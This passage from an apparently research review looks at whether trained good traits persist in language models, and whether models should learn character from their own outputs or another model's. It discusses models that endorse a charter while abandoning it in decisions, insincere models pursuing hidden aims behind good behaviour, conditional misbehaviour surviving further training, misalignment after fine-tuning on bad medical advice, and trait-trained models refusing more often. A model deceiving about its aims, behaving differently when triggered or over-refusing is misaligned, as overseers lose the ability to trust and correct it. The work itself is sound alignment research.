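After this training, the 110B model still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. But its decisions had become more sensitive to cost, and it abandoned the charter more often as the fair choice got more expensive. Interviewing the model would have missed this change, which was obvious in its decisions. The same difference between what a model says and what it does makes it hard to tell whether a trait has lasted in a chatbot that also works as an agent.

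### Rewarding a model's own good answers

The studies so far mostly trained traits using text the model did not write. The closest comparison using a model's own output is OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They used RL to reward the model's answers for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. Conversations rewarded for these traits made up 5% of the training, and the rest was standard RL. They trained a control model with the same amount of compute, using only standard RL.

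The trained model did better than the control on 44 of 53 tests outside the training set, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were only about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for cheating on programming tasks.

To test resistance to prompts, the researchers told both models to adopt various personas. The scores are averages over five tests of health and mental health advice, where higher is better:

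| Persona in the prompt | Control | With trait training | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 | 0.060 |
| Harmful medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 | 0.192 |
| Source of forbidden mental health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 | 0.239 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.065 |

Under the harmful medical persona, the lead tripled, so retention was well over 100%. The trained model was no less responsive to the helpful persona, which suggests it had not become harder to steer in general. It refused more often than the control, in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%. Refusals do not explain the broader gains, since the trained model also did better on most tests when the researchers compared only questions both models had answered.

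Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.08 and the comparison model's by 0.36. On questions about the model's own goals and values, the drops were 0.07 and 0.46. But the comparison model had not gone through RL, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long period of RL might make behavior harder to dislodge. The test therefore doesn't show that rewarding good traits caused the smaller drops.

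This also does not show that the model's own text was responsible. In another control, the model wrote answers in the same conversations, but the grader rewarded general helpfulness. None of the ten tests improved significantly, compared with seven when the grader rewarded the traits, so writing its own answers was not enough. To find out whether it helped, researchers would have to train the same model on another model's equally good answers and repeat the persona and fine-tuning tests. The paper also does not compare model sizes, so testing the effect of size would require models of several sizes.

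### Whose text for an insincere student?

Whether a model should learn its character from its own text may depend on what is already behind its good behavior. In 2026, researchers working on character training put forward an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A sincere model gives good reasons and acts on them. Training that rewards both will strengthen the connection between them.
2. An insincere model gives the same reasons and takes the same actions, but only because they serve a hidden aim. Training on its own outputs then strengthens the connection between the hidden aim and the good behavior.
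3. Another model's reasoning may draw on different processes inside the student. Training on it could let the insincere ones fade.
4. An insincere student should therefore learn from another model, and a sincere one from its own outputs.

The researchers were unsure whether this picture was correct. Subliminal learning gives the second step some support, since number lists passed on far more of a hidden preference when a copy of the student had written them. If an insincere model's aim works like a preference for owls, training it on its own text could preserve that aim even when every answer is good. It may well not work that way, since a plan to deceive is much more complicated than a favorite animal.

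The third step works only if unused processes fade, and the evidence for this is less encouraging. The conditional behavior that Hubinger and colleagues trained into models survived further training that seldom triggered it, especially in the largest models. Students also easily recovered their old way of reasoning after off-model SFT, so training on another model's text might mask a hidden aim without removing it.

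Baines and colleagues' experiment is also relevant to this step. The examples of good behavior that fit both motives were borrowed text, since a program had generated the decisions, yet training on them did not remove the motive each model had learned from the documents. The argument could still hold, because those examples contained only a short decision, with none of the reasoning that is supposed to reach different processes.

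*Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies models that behave well until a prompt resembles one from their training, as can happen after inoculation prompting. DeepSeek-V3.1 misbehaved in 18.4% of such cases after training on answers that another model wrote without reasoning. The rate fell to 6.3% with answers that Qwen3-32B wrote after reasoning, and to 3.1% when the training data also included that reasoning. Another model's reasoning can evidently help, but all three training sets were off-policy, so the comparison doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3.1's own reasoning would have helped less.

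The advice for sincere students is also doubtful. *RL's Razor* found that training on a model's own outputs preserved old skills, but that finding is about skills rather than motives, and Piskorz and colleagues got a different result. Baines and colleagues tested how well a motive lasted under both approaches in a 26B model. After SFT on examples the model did not produce, which fit both motives, the model that had read about the charter followed it 34 points more often than a control did. After RL on its own decisions in the same kind of task, without written reasoning, the lead was only 8 points. This is a counterexample to the advice, but it does not measure the effect of authorship, because the training algorithm also changed.

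Training a model on its own usual text can also preserve mediocre motives. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on some 10,000 of its ordinary answers to ethical dilemmas, keeping only those in which it behaved well. Misalignment on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they added instructions about values while collecting the answers and removed them before training, misalignment fell to about 3%. The same model wrote these better answers, but they were off-policy because the instructions changed what it would normally write. They also explained more of the reasons for behaving well. The argument leaves out this third option, in which the student learns from the best answers it can give when instructed instead of its usual ones. The tests measured how far the behavior spread but not how long it lasted.

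Even if every step of the argument is right, a developer has to know whether a student is sincere, because the argument gives opposite advice for sincere and insincere students. Baines and colleagues' models gave similar answers in conversation before and after their behavior reversed, so asking the model would not be enough to tell. Choosing the right advice may matter more in large models if hidden behavior persists longer in them, but nobody has tested the argument at several sizes.

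No study so far appears to vary model size and the author of the text while also varying the test of persistence. Baines and colleagues came closest, comparing several model sizes in one experiment and two sources of decisions in another. A fuller experiment would take several sizes of one model family and teach each the same trait twice, once from another model's answers and once from its own selected answers. Training should stop when the trait is equally strong in every model, because a stronger trait can weaken more and, if Ji and colleagues are right, weakens faster. Each model would then go through all three tests alongside a control of the same size. The open character training recipe would be a convenient starting point because it already uses both kinds of text.
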